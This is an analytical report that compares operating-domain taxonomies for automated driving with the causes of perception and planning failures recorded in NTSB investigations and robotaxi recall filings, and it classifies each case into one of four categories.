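# Operating-domain attributes and the actual causes of perception failure in automated driving

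## What an operating-domain description lists and what a perception network receives

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and choosing what to do next. Almost all such systems work only in limited conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather or as a slow shuttle on a fixed route through a park. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. Developers describe it in ordinary words and numbers, covering road types, rainfall, time of day and kinds of traffic. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. ODDs matter most at levels 3 and 4, where the system drives by itself inside its ODD. When it reaches the edge of its ODD, a level 3 system can prompt a person to take over, while a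 level 4 system has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop on its own.

Perception is the part of the system that locates lanes, vehicles and people, and deep neural networks now do much of that work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers tune on recorded examples. Such a network may miss a pedestrian because of heavy rain, which an ODD description will mention, or because of a slight warp in the windshield or the pattern on a coat, which the description will probably leave out. Determining how often unmentioned things cause real failures requires evidence, and weighing that evidence takes some knowledge of what an ODD description contains and what a network receives as input.

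### Who writes an ODD, and for what

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, sets out the international rules for writing an ODD. A manufacturer uses the description to tell others what the vehicle can and cannot do, and to build its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Testers derive scenarios from it and check whether a given scenario falls inside the ODD, outside it or on its boundary. Regulators and insurers read it to learn where the vehicle may go. A city council may also write one as part of the tender for a shuttle service.

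An example from the concept paper for OpenODD shows why people find ODD descriptions useful. OpenODD is a machine-readable language for ODDs developed by ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers, tool vendors and research institutes. In the example, an imaginary city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. An imaginary vehicle has an ODD that allows at most medium traffic density, excludes cyclists and covers only sun and rain. Anyone who compares the two lists can conclude, without examining the vehicle's software, that it must not drive itself in that city.

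ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will run, and concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in that domain. (An attribute is a named property with a set of allowed values, such as rainfall intensity.) In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy". He argues that the published lists describe attributes of the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever the engineers change that system's sensors.

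### Three branches, and where they stop

ISO 34503 grew out of the British Standards Institution (BSI) document *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually cited as PAS 1883. BSI withdrew that edition on 25 March 2025. Its successor, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. The 2020 text still shows how detailed these descriptions can get, and it has the same three branches as ISO 34503: scenery (what does not move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (what moves).

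| Branch | Attribute | Finest values in PAS 1883 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road surface | Asphalt, concrete slabs, cobblestones, gravel; cracks, potholes, ruts, swells; icy, wet, flooded, mirage |
| Scenery | Signs | Information, regulatory or warning; variable or uniform; full-time or temporary |
| Scenery | Fixed structures | Buildings, street lights, street furniture, vegetation |
| Environment | Rainfall | Five bands, from light (under 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (over 100 mm/h) |
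| Environment | Illumination | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux; height and direction of the sun; cloud cover in eighths; artificial light |
| Dynamic | Traffic | Density, volume, flow rate, type of road user, presence of special vehicles such as ambulances |
| Dynamic | Subject vehicle | Speed; optionally its route and the manoeuvres it can make |

The attributes vary in detail. Wind has thirteen classes and roundabouts have five types, each with or without signals, while buildings and vegetation are not subdivided. Road users are listed only by kind: pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, people on mobility scooters and animals. No entry covers the colour of a coat, a person's posture or the picture on the back of a van, and none covers the camera, lens or windshield. Most attributes are scene-level descriptors, which give properties of the surroundings, and a few are object-level,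 about a single thing in the scene. There are no image-level descriptors, such as blur or contrast in the recorded picture, though some would fit naturally in ISO 34503's informative annex on conditions inside the vehicle.

BSI chose some entries with sensors in mind. It lists mirage, for example, because reflections off the road can affect sensors. But snowfall has three classes based on how far a person can see, and BSI notes that visibility is a human measure that applies directly only to sensors that work in visible light. The rainfall figure is an average over some period and area, so the rain at the car may be far heavier than the stated value. Even the numerical attributes therefore describe the weather around the vehicle and don't specify what reaches the sensor.

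An ODD built on this taxonomy can be short. BSI prints one for the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It permits shared space, straight and curved paths, wet ground, shallow snow and standing water, wind up to 15 m/s, and rain up to 10 mm/h. It also permits operation by day and night, and around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised traffic. It excludes potholes and ruts.

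The list is a minimum that anyone may extend. The draft scope for the newer guide, in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. A particular company's ODD may therefore include factors that the standard taxonomy omits, but only if someone suspected that those factors mattered.

### From sensor values to detections

In a camera behind the windshield, a lens focuses light onto a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Software turns the readings into an image, which is an array of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6,220,800 numbers, commonly whole numbers from 0 to 255. The network receives this array, which has no field for attributes such as "night" or "wet road". Engineers can also supply other inputs, such as earlier frames or map data.

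In a common kind of detector, the first layer takes each small patch of the image, say three pixels by three, multiplies the values by learned weights, adds them up and sets negative results to zero. The next layer does the same to the resulting array. After many layers, each number depends on a large area of the original image. The last layers compute, for each of thousands of candidate positions, four numbers that define a box, plus a score for each class of object. Software then drops every box whose score falls below a threshold and merges duplicates. The remaining detections, such as "pedestrian, 0.87, at this position", go to the parts of the system that track objects and plan the vehicle's path.

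A lidar emits laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each pulse takes to return. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness. The network typically sorts this point cloud into grid cells, computes a few numbers per cell and then processes the grid much as it would an image, except that the boxes it predicts around objects are three-dimensional.

The weights come from training. People mark the correct boxes and classes on a large set of recorded frames, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network's average error on those frames is low. Rain affects the weights only through the pixel values it changes. Any pixel pattern that happens to correlate with the correct answer can also shape them, whether or not people have a word for it.

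Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe the difference with two probability distributions. One is over the ODD, which humans describe by weather, road features and traffic. The other is over sensor data, in the form of pixels or points. The sensor data distribution depends on the state of the world, but it also differs between two sensors in the same world, and it can change as a single sensor ages even if the ODD does not.

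A description with twenty attributes, each with five possible values, allows 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, attribute combinations. The number of possible arrays of the size given above is 256 to the power 6,220,800, which has about fifteen million digits. Nearly all of those arrays are noise that no camera would ever record, but the rest still include an enormous variety of images for each attribute combination.

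Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, still see a use for ODD descriptions. They argue that an ODD has to be coarse, because nobody can specify a scene down to its pixels, and that its proper job is to steer data collection. If a developer records in many real places under many conditions, the unspecified details should turn up in the data by chance. This defence is reasonable and ought to work for common details, but it is weak for rare ones, and Abrecht and colleagues themselves warn that rare events can matter as much for safety as frequent ones.

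### The competence region

Here, a trained network's competence region means the set of inputs on which it meets its stated performance requirement. This definition works only if the requirement applies to single frames, for example that the network must find every pedestrian within 60 metres and place each bounding box accurately enough. A requirement to find 99.9% of pedestrians sets an average and doesn't specify which frames may fail.

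In Shakeri's notation, the world has attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations of one value for each attribute. The ODD is the subset of those combinations that satisfies statements such as "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". A competence region, by contrast, is a set of pixel arrays or point clouds. Retraining the network can move the boundary of its competence region without changing the ODD.

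The labels for an imaginary frame from a shuttle operating under the Capri description would read: shared space, straight, level, uniform surface, wet, rain at 3 mm/h, daytime, eight eighths cloud, pedestrians present. Every value is permitted. The labels leave out that a water drop on the lens smears the left third of the picture, that a man in a grey raincoat is in front of a grey concrete wall with his head hidden by an umbrella, and that a hoarding behind him shows a life-size photograph of runners. They also leave out the exposure time and image compression. If the network gave the man a score of 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, a slightly larger drop might lower the score to 0.45 and remove him from the output without changing any of the labels.

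The ODD and the competence region therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Some frames inside the ODD lie outside the competence region, and these are the dangerous ones. The network will also perform well on some frames outside the ODD, perhaps some from a snowy night.

The introduction to PAS 1883 describes the ODD as the environment in which the system *can* drive safely. On that wording, any place where perception fails was never part of the ODD, so the statement "the vehicle is safe within its ODD" is true by definition. The formal definition in the same document, taken from SAE J3016, refers to the conditions for which the system was *designed*. This definition is the useful one because it makes the ODD a specification that a vehicle can fail to meet.

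The same contrast has a simple statistical form. Let *a* be an attribute combination and *u* an unlisted factor, meaning a property of the scene, sensor or image that changes the error rate but is no attribute in the ODD description in use. Then

$$P(\text{error} \mid a) = P(u \mid a)\,P(\text{error} \mid a, u) + P(\text{not } u \mid a)\,P(\text{error} \mid a, \text{not } u)$$

Suppose the network errs on half of the frames with the factor and on 0.1% of the others, and the factor is present in one test frame in a thousand. The measured error rate for the combination is then about 0.15%, which looks acceptable. If the vehicle later operates in a district where the factor is present in one frame in twenty, the rate rises to about 2.6%. The change in the factor's frequency is a domain shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data encountered in use, and none of the attributes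 records it.

### What an ODD leaves unmentioned

Whether an ODD includes an unlisted factor depends on a convention. A permissive reading allows whatever the description does not mention, and a restrictive reading excludes it. ASAM's concept paper recommends the restrictive reading by default and keeps the permissive one available for wide ODDs. It also advises writers to state numerical attributes in either case, since a permissive description with no lane width would admit a lane 1.5 metres wide. The released standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, published on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025), has modular rules for including and excluding conditions.

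*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) treats the permissive form as the inverse of the restrictive one and says that a writer could reproduce the permissive form with default values. This works for any factor in the taxonomy but not for an unlisted one, because neither form has a place to list it.

ASAM addresses this case by quoting a 2020 paper from MUSICC, a British project that built a catalogue of driving scenarios. A restrictive ODD clearly excludes a real-world condition that the taxonomy lacks, since nobody designed the system specifically for an unforeseen feature. The MUSICC paper finds it unclear whether a permissive ODD allows the condition. Read literally, though, the permissive rule includes it. The developer would then be responsible for the hoarding with the runners, even though no test plan derived from the attributes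 would cover it.

The restrictive answer, which places any unlisted factor outside the ODD, is tidier but has two defects. First, every real frame contains unlisted factors, such as the exact grey of a wall or the grain of the asphalt. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude all driving, so people would apply it selectively, to whatever looked strange after a crash. Second, BSI requires the system to monitor its ODD attributes while it drives and to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, where safety calls for it. The system cannot monitor a factor that has no corresponding attribute, so the vehicle will keep driving when that factor appears.

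Another rule in PAS 1883 has the opposite effect. Anyone who names an attribute at a high level must also comply with all its sub-attributes, even those the description doesn't mention. A developer who permits junctions, for example, must cover every type of junction in the taxonomy. The rule stops at the taxonomy's lowest level, but the same reasoning seems to apply to finer details. A developer who permits pedestrians has presumably also permitted pedestrians in grey raincoats. That is also the better working assumption for judging safety, because the vehicle will have to respond to such pedestrians when it meets them.

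### Classifying a failure

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down, describes a chain of causes that leads to hazardous behaviour by a vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues apply this chain to neural networks. A triggering condition, which is a specific condition of the scenario, activates a weakness in the network. The network's output is then wrong or incomplete, and this may lead to hazardous behaviour. Comparing the triggering condition with the ODD taxonomy gives four categories.

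- **Absent.** No attribute in the taxonomy describes the factor that triggered the failure. A sticker designed to make a network overlook a stop sign belongs here, and so does a distortion in the windshield.
- **Too coarse.** An attribute covers the factor, but its value also covers many conditions that the system handles well. A newly introduced sign that orders drivers to stop is a "regulatory sign" like any other. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many training sets lack and which a network would generally classify as pedestrians; "vulnerable road user" covers them and says nothing about the difference.
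- **Mishandled.** The taxonomy describes the factor well enough and the system failed anyway. A shuttle that misses a pedestrian because of 8 mm/h of rain, when its ODD permits 10, is a case of this. So is a vehicle that keeps driving itself in fog that its ODD excludes.
- **Not perception.** The networks reported the scene adequately, and the error lay in prediction, planning, braking, a map or the conduct of a person.

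Only failures in the categories "absent" and "too coarse" are evidence of a gap between ODD vocabulary and the causes of failure. If the vocabulary describes a condition adequately but the system mishandles it, the problem is the system or its testing.

Distinguishing "absent" from "too coarse" requires a rule, because almost any factor can be filed under a listed attribute. The sticker, for example, is on a regulatory sign. A workable rule is that an attribute is too coarse if a finer subdivision, of the same kind as those already in the taxonomy, would have isolated the factor, and that the factor is absent otherwise. The attribute is too coarse for the new stop sign, since more types of sign would isolate it, but the sticker is absent because no list of sign types would isolate it.

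Hindsight is a harder problem, because after any crash someone can add the missing attribute and declare the taxonomy complete. The comparison therefore has to use the description in force before the event or, if the developer has not published one, the ISO 34503 taxonomy. Some events also belong in more than one category. If a network stops detecting a pedestrian for a second and the planning software then discards all its data on her path, both faults contributed, and an analyst who records only one has prejudged the cause.

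## Crash investigations and recall filings

If factors missing from ODD descriptions often cause perception failures, some should appear in crash records. Two US federal agencies produce the most useful records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a small number of accidents in depth, using data from the vehicle, and publishes long reports with a probable cause and recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and supervises recalls. A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its software files a short form, the Part 573 report, describing the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. Robotaxi companies generally own their cars, so a recall usually means a software update, which they have often finished before they file the form.

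The form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi companies of Alphabet and General Motors, left that space empty or marked it "not reported" in all nine of their recalls discussed below. Anything they disclosed about causes is in the defect description, which is rarely longer than a few paragraphs.

### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

The fullest of these accounts of what an automated vehicle perceived before a crash comes from the NTSB's investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Uber had set no limits on lighting for its tests in Tempe, but had restricted them to premapped routes on urban and rural roads, speeds of at most 45 mph, and weather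 without heavy rain or snow. The drive met all of these conditions.

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software logged no sensor fault. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened, but the software never classified her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
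| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

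The misclassification was harmful because the software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as stationary. When a class lasted longer than one update, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, although she was walking steadily into it.

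The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared false alarms and expected the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down at a television show she was streaming on her phone. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it struck the pedestrian.

A rough calculation helps to separate these faults. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the object as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. That label was close enough to the truth, and if the software had kept the object's earlier positions, it could have extrapolated from about three seconds of sideways movement. Uber later changed the software so that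 a reclassified object keeps its history and the car brakes as hard as its limits permit even when it can only soften a crash, but neither change improved the classifier's ability to recognise a person with a bicycle.

Some press accounts instead blame how the software treated pedestrians away from crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as writing that the design had no consideration for jaywalkers. The final NTSB report describes a narrower limitation. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still predict a crossing if it classified them continuously as pedestrians, which it failed to do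 in this case.

The investigators did not identify which feature of the scene caused the misclassification. It may have been the bicycle in front of her body, or the bicycle's reflectors, none of which faced the approaching car. The factor was absent from Uber's limits, the description then in force, because they did not mention road users. PAS 1883, which BSI published two years later, includes pedestrians, but the attribute is too coarse to isolate her without a subdivision for people pushing something. The lost history and the delayed braking belong under "not perception". All of these contributed, and the calculation suggests that the faults after classification were enough to make the error fatal.

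On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Cruise reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that its collision-detection software then misclassified the impact as a side impact. The software could respond to side impacts by pulling the car out of traffic, and it did so here, dragging the pedestrian forward when the car should have stayed still. Cruise found that the error could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

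PAS 1883 has no attribute for posture, so its taxonomy does not include this triggering condition. It is less clear whether this was a perception failure. The software misjudged what had happened, which resembles one, but Cruise did not disclose whether a neural network or hand-written rules made the judgement.

### Errors in predicting movement

In three recalls, the perception software had apparently detected the other vehicle without trouble. On 23 March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise described the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car's software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. The software kept estimating the hidden section's motion, calculated that it was still moving ahead, and predicted that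 the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing, and the car braked too late. A software release on 12 January had introduced the error, and Cruise replaced the software two days after the crash.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind struck the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck it while it was still being towed. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup's rearmost axle was turned and it never fell into line behind the truck. In a public account, Waymo (2024) called this a "persistent orientation mismatch". Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point, and a predictor that has learned this pattern will make errors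 on a vehicle that doesn't.

Waymo's school-bus recall involved a familiar object and a software change. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, and also not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of others. After that, the software sometimes classified cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, and the cars drove past the stop arm. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

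On the companies' accounts, all three cases belong in the category "not perception", so they are poor evidence that perception networks fail on things an ODD leaves out. They still give little reason to rely on attribute coverage. An ODD is no more likely to include a pickup towed backwards at an angle than a warp in the windshield, and a test plan derived from its attributes would miss both. The school-bus failure shows a different weakness. The cars' behaviour got worse after the August release, although the buses and streets were the same and an ODD would have described them the same way.

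Waymo's explanation of the school-bus failures may be wrong or incomplete. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has since opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, because most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB has started its own investigation. If the network failed to detect a stop arm in some of the later incidents, those incidents will need a different category.

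### Trailers, poles, gates and a dim traffic light

The Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, has competing explanations, each of which puts it in a different category. On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under a semitrailer that was turning across the highway, and the car's driver died. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The conditions were about as easy as an ODD can specify. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) records clear weather, a dry road, a high sun behind the car, and a witness who saw no problem with glare. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither its collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated.

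Tesla said the system failed to perceive the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky", as Cars.com reported in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*. Low contrast between an object and its background is a property of the image, and a more detailed list of weather or vehicle types would not isolate it. On Tesla's account, then, the factor was absent from the operating-domain attributes.

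NHTSA emphasised the direction of the trailer. Its crash report cites a research project that had validated radar, cameras and combinations of the two for preventing or softening rear-end collisions, but not for collisions with vehicles crossing the car's path. NHTSA found no defect in Tesla's system, reasoning that automatic braking in cars of that period was not designed to work reliably in collisions with crossing vehicles. On this account, an attribute for traffic was too coarse because it did not separate vehicles ahead from vehicles crossing.

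Restricting the steering function by road type, an ordinary attribute, might also have prevented the crash. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the function only on highways whose access is limited to entry and exit ramps. The highway near Williston did not limit access this way, but the car's software treated it as a "preferred roadway" and allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. This was a mishandled condition because the manual contained a suitable limit that the car did not enforce.

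The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the inattention of the car's driver, who relied too heavily on the automation. It found that Tesla's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways the manual warned against. NHTSA's reconstruction supports the emphasis on the car's driver, who should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, or about 230 metres at 74 mph. Attributing the crash to the two drivers puts it under "not perception".

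A later crash gives some support to the explanation based on crossing traffic. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another Tesla going under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The truck was moving at about 11 mph, and the trailer again sheared off the car's roof. Two such similar crashes are easier to attribute to a general weakness with crossing vehicles than to the sky on one afternoon, though contrast may still have mattered at Williston.

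A wooden utility pole in Phoenix exposed a combination of faults. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger when it hit the pole at 8 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes poles on both sides that stood level with the road surface, with no kerb, and yellow stripes that marked the path for vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

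- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which should be low for a plastic bag but not for a utility pole. According to *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty, and Waymo has not explained how the low score for poles got through peer review, simulation and road tests.

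The four conditions may rarely have occurred together in testing. If each held at one pole in twenty, independently of the others, all four would coincide at one pole in 160,000, and a test programme could encounter each of them thousands of times without a collision. The pole itself is a case of "too coarse", because PAS 1883 lists street furniture and a finer list could include poles at road level. The missing edge was a fault in the map.

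Gates and chains were involved in many more collisions than the pole, but Waymo explained those collisions less. By the time of the recall, NHTSA and Waymo had counted sixteen collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response to the detection. Poor detection is plausible because a chain across a driveway covers few pixels and returns few lidar points, and subdividing the barrier category would isolate that problem. But Waymo's wording is equally compatible with a car that detected every chain and didn't stop.

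A smaller case comes closer to showing an unlisted factor. In spring 2026, a video showed a Waymo car apparently running a red light in Dallas. The company told a local television station that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. If Waymo is right, the missing factor was the lamp's brightness, which a taxonomy would not capture by adding more types of signal. The only evidence for this is one sentence from the company.

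The other item is a Cruise recall over unexpected hard braking, which covered 1,194 units according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise gave several possible reasons, one of which was that the sensors became less precise when other road users followed the car very closely. Cruise did not disclose how often this reason applied. This is the only one of the nine recalls in which a company named an effect on the sensors themselves. Traffic density, the nearest attribute in PAS 1883, does not capture it, because a single cyclist close behind the car can produce the effect on an otherwise empty road.

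### Floods, closed ramps and smoke

Several recalls in 2026 involve conditions that an ODD can describe in ordinary words. PAS 1883 lists flooding under road-surface conditions, roadworks under temporary structures and smoke under airborne particles. A perception failure in any of these conditions would normally count as mishandled.

The flooding case is the clearest example of an error in decision-making rather than perception. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in.

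As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A developer could hardly do this without named attributes, and the speed of the change suggests they are useful. The remedy was not enough. About a month later, after videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, the Dallas Observer reported. Forecasts and maps measure the danger only indirectly, because water collects in particular dips in the road.

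The roadworks recall followed events in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones closing off a lane on 18 May and entered lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the California events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

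The missed ramp signs count as mishandled because they were perception failures in a condition listed in the taxonomy. They could count as "too coarse" instead if the network performed poorly only on signs of a particular design, but Waymo did not report any such pattern. The events in California may mix a perception failure with a planning error. Waymo's remedy addresses both by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them higher priority. The updated software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which provides some protection when recognition is uncertain.

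Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a software recall in July 2026 because smoke may confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Smoke is a listed attribute, so the recall provisionally counts as a mishandled condition, but the category could change with the details. A thin haze over a whole district and a dense plume across one lane can both be labeled smoke. If the system handled the haze but not the plume, that would show that the attribute is too coarse.

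### Applying the four categories

Neither Waymo nor Cruise published a detailed ODD with these filings, so the table below classifies the nine recalls by the standard taxonomy. Each vehicle count comes from the manufacturer.

| Recall | Vehicles or units | Remedy | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | 300 | Software, 25 March 2023 | Not perception |
| Cruise, pedestrian on the ground (2023) | 950 | Update to collision detection | Absent, or not perception |
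| Waymo, towed pickup (2024) | 444 | Software, by 12 January 2024 | Not perception |
| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | 672 | Software and map, by 6 June 2024 | Too coarse; also a map fault |
| Cruise, hard braking (2024) | 1,194 | Recall covers software from before 14 May 2024 | Partly absent |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2025) | 1,212 | Software, by 26 December 2024 | Too coarse, or not perception |
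| Waymo, school buses (2025) | 3,067 | Software, by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is checking whether it worked | Not perception |
| Waymo, flooded roads (2026) | 3,791 | Narrower ODD; final remedy still in development in May 2026 | Not perception |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks (2026) | 3,871 | Software, by 29 June 2026 | Mishandled; possibly also planning |

Four of the nine recalls had nothing to do with perception, and a fifth involved roadworks, which the taxonomy lists. None of the other four is a clear example of an unlisted factor causing a perception network to fail. The best candidates in the whole record are the white trailer at Williston, the dimmed light in Dallas, the pedestrian on the ground and the road users following closely behind Cruise's cars. In all four cases, the company that built the system supplied the explanation.

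Many of the triggers were specific configurations that no ODD would list, such as an angled pickup, or a pole at road level combined with a gap in the map. This was true whichever part of the software then failed. An ODD described attribute by attribute would have given little warning of these configurations. However, this evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that unlisted factors are the main cause of serious failures.

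### Missing rates and missing causes

The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet rather than the severity of the defect. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 3,871 in July 2026 because its fleet had grown, and both times it estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The counts also don't give the probability of failure. The gates-and-chains filing doesn't include how often Waymo cars encounter chains, which is needed to calculate how often they hit them. The Robot Report gives the company's figures of more than 250,000 paid trips a week and over 1,500 vehicles at around the time of that recall, but the service was smaller when most of the sixteen collisions happened, and most trips presumably involved no chain.

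The companies call their cases rare without giving a rate. Waymo described the chance of meeting a pickup towed in that way as "exceptionally low", even though two of its cars met the same pickup within minutes. The failures are also not independent, because cars in a fleet run the same software. A single closed ramp or badly towed pickup can cause a series of identical failures, as happened with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in California. The thirteen cars in construction zones are therefore weaker evidence of how common the underlying fault is than thirteen independent failures would be, but stronger evidence of how much harm it could do.

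Broader databases cover more crashes but give little information about their causes. The Dallas Observer reported NHTSA figures of 118 crashes involving automated driving systems in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. Without the miles driven and the cause of each crash, it is unclear whether the decline reflects safer cars, less driving or late reports. Austin's public dashboard had recorded 31 incidents in 2026 by mid-May, including two failures to stop for a school bus's stop arm, while Dallas had no equivalent dashboard. NHTSA also opened an inquiry into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas, after sixteen crashes in Dallas and Austin. Investigators watched footage of cars that merged into other vehicles, failed to slow behind them or hit stationary objects. They suspected excessive assertiveness and insufficient competence, but that description doesn't show whether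 the cars had detected what they hit.

How cases are selected introduces a further bias. The NTSB investigated the Tempe and Williston crashes because people died, and recalls followed collisions, traffic citations and an encounter with floodwater. If a network misses a distant pedestrian for half a second and then detects her, there is normally no public record, even if an unlisted factor caused the miss. Crash records could therefore understate the share of perception errors that come from unlisted factors. They could still accurately reflect the share that matters for safety, since a brief miss that later frames correct may do no harm. The public records are not enough to determine which is true.

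Companies might also overstate unlisted factors, because a faint lamp or a strangely towed truck makes a failure sound harder to foresee than a flaw in ordinary planning code does. Waymo, however, openly blamed its own prediction and yielding logic for the school-bus failures. Legal caution also encourages vague wording, such as the "or" in the gates-and-chains filing and the "and/or" in the roadworks filing.

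The most serious limitation of these records is that they reveal very little about image-level factors. If a warp in the windshield or an image compression artefact had caused a Waymo car to miss a ramp sign, the filing could still have read "did not recognize". Even for the Tempe crash, where investigators had Uber's data and a playback of the sensor recordings, the published timeline gives the classifier's outputs without identifying what in the lidar points or pixels produced them. To find that out, someone would have to remove the bicycle from the recorded scene or change the background, run the network again and compare the results. Neither the NTSB's account of the crash nor any of the nine recall filings describes such a test.

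## Experiments that change the background, texture or appearance of objects

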